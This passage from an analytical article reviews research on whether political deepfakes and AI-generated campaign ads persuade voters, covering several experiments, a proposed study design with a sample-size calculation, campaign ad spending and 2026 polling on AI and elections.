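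Nearly half of the people who saw a deepfake believed it, about the same share as believed the audio or text version. The video also didn't make people dislike Warren more than the other versions did. This is evidence against the feeling, common in Wilmington, that realistic video is especially persuasive. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers made their deepfakes with technology from about 2020, and because everyone in an experiment pays attention to the text. Outside an experiment, people may watch a strange video to the end but skip a leaflet.

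In the second experiment, participants tried to tell real clips of politicians from fake ones. Participants' party had little effect on how well they spotted the fakes but a large effect on how they judged the real clips, which they often dismissed as fake when the footage was bad for their own side.

Tom Dobber and colleagues found in *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (2021) that a deepfake could damage a politician. Their experiment, with 278 participants in the Netherlands, used a fake video of Sybrand Buma, a former leader of the country's Christian Democrats, making a tasteless joke about the crucifixion. People who saw it thought less of Buma than people who didn't, but generally no less of his party. The exception was a small group of religious voters, whom such a joke would be most likely to offend, who also thought less of the party.

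A study this small can reliably detect only fairly large effects, so if it finds one, the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. The study also compared the deepfake with a version of the video without the joke. A newspaper report that Buma had made the joke might have hurt him just as much, but the study didn't test that.

Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. Only about 15% believed that Obama had said it. Many more were unsure, and these people trusted news on social media less. In one version, the comedian Jordan Peele appears and explains that he is doing the voice, so some participants were told that the clip was fake. The researchers asked about belief and trust, but not whether the clip made people like Obama less.

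More recent work hasn't filled that gap. Clark and Lewandowsky's fake confessions were believable accusations, and the people confessing weren't candidates.

### Whether anyone has tested open mockery

No published experiment appears to have shown voters an obviously impossible deepfake of a real candidate and measured how they then planned to vote. Some studies are similar, but each differs from that experiment in a different way.

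Barari and colleagues also showed some people the impersonator's original performance as a skit, without Warren's face, which tested the effect of open mockery by an actress. The yoga ad instead used its target's real face and showed her doing something nobody could believe.

Tina Fey's impression of Sarah Palin is the best-known case outside the laboratory. For *The Fey Effect* (2012), Jody Baumgartner, Jonathan Morris and Natasha Walth surveyed young adults during the 2008 campaign. Those who had watched Fey's sketch of the vice-presidential debate approved of Palin less afterwards than those who hadn't, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the two groups. But the researchers couldn't choose who watched. People who already found Palin ridiculous had more reason to tune in, and statistical adjustments only partly correct for this. The sketch was also much funnier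 than Lee's ad, and it came from comedians instead of an opposing campaign.

In *All Joking Aside* (2007), Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne used comedy routines about social issues to study whether humour persuades people. People argued less with a message when it was funny, as Todd Stiefel would have predicted. But they also dismissed it as just a joke, so at first it persuaded them no better than a serious version. The jokes showed some signs of having more influence a week later, perhaps because people had forgotten to discount them.

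If this carries over to political ads, Lee's label, with its "silly video clips", would have encouraged viewers to discount everything in the ad, including the claim about Bichler's supporters. A few weeks later, they might have remembered something about her and the police but forgotten the source. That would be the worst outcome for Bichler, because the claim is probably false. This scenario is only a guess, and Gerber's finding that the effects of ads fade quickly is evidence against it.

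A proper test would be simple to design. Researchers could write one script containing the same two claims and the word "bonkers", then randomly assign people to hear it over an ordinary photograph of the candidate, a cartoon, a lookalike actress, the impossible AI video or a believable one. A control group would watch something unrelated. Comparing the photograph with the impossible video would show what the deepfake adds to the words, which Lee and Bichler disagreed about most. The researchers would ask about both the sponsor and the target, and ask again some weeks later.

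An experiment needs many participants to detect a small effect on votes. Suppose the ad moves votes by 0.7 points in an evenly divided electorate, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting it. They would need roughly 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*² people in each group, where *p* is the share voting for the candidate (0.5) and *d* is the effect (0.007). This comes to about 80,000 people per group, so two groups would need far more people than the 92,253 who voted for Bichler or Lee. Asking people beforehand how they plan to vote reduces the number considerably, and changes in how much people like a candidate are easier to detect than changes in votes. But campaigns could learn almost nothing from an experiment with a few hundred participants that found no effect on votes.

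### Why campaigns use AI ads anyway

Campaigns have made many AI ads despite a lack of good evidence that they win votes. The Wesleyan Media Project counted 220 such ads through October 11, and its totals work out to about $620,000 per ad. Not all of these ads resemble Lee's, and counts of paid ads leave out videos that politicians simply post online.

This spending doesn't show that the ads work. Most of it presumably paid for airtime, which the campaigns would have bought anyway for other ads. AI lowers the cost of making an ad, and a cheaper ad needs to win fewer votes to be worthwhile. In a close race, very few may be enough. If about 100 of Bradley's voters in District 42 had switched to McGinn in 2024, McGinn would have won. In a race that close, a campaign manager could reasonably try an ad that moves half a percent of voters, as long as it doesn't put off as many.

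Campaigns also learn very little from their results, for the same reasons that the vote in District 7 is hard to interpret. National Republicans' ad about Jamie Ager and the drag performer, unlike Lee's, was a believable fake. Ager won too, by 196,252 votes to 141,886, or 58.0% of the two-party vote. Bitzer wrote a few days before the election that forecasters already rated the race as leaning Democratic and that the ad might still help mobilise Republicans. Early voting had also started by then, and Ager received about three-quarters of his votes that way, some probably from people who hadn't seen the ad. Both targets' wins might discourage other campaigns from copying these ads, but they aren't good evidence that the ads backfired.

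### What the public thinks

In the national survey by Catawba College and YouGov in September 2026, 53% of Americans said AI's overall effect on democracy would be negative, and 68% were very or somewhat concerned about its use in that year's midterm elections. More, 78%, were concerned about AI spreading misleading political content that looks real. That figure is less informative than it seems, because the question already describes the content as misleading. The question also doesn't fit this ad, whose main picture doesn't look like a real event.

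According to Bitzer, 85% of respondents favoured requiring labels on AI-generated political content. The same share favoured making it illegal to distribute AI content that "falsely depicts a candidate or election official" saying or doing something they didn't. Support this broad must include many Republicans, even though their party made most of the AI ads.

It's unclear how many of these people would want to ban Lee's ad. The question literally covers it, since Bichler never did what the video shows, but people who hear "falsely depicts" probably think of a fake meant to fool viewers. The question also doesn't mention satire or free speech, and support usually drops when a pollster brings up a proposal's drawbacks. A poll that showed people the yoga ad and the Ager ad and asked about each would have been more useful for this dispute.

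Most respondents (72%) also thought AI would make people less confident that election content is real. That could help politicians who call genuine footage fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, tested this tactic on more than 15,000 Americans. The researchers described real scandals and had the politician involved dismiss the story as misinformation. The denial won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but it mostly failed when they had watched a video of it. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was common, so the same denial might work better today.

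When respondents ranked who should be responsible for regulating AI political content, 36% put the federal government first, 18% chose the companies that make AI tools, and 11% chose state governments, which have passed nearly all of the laws so far.
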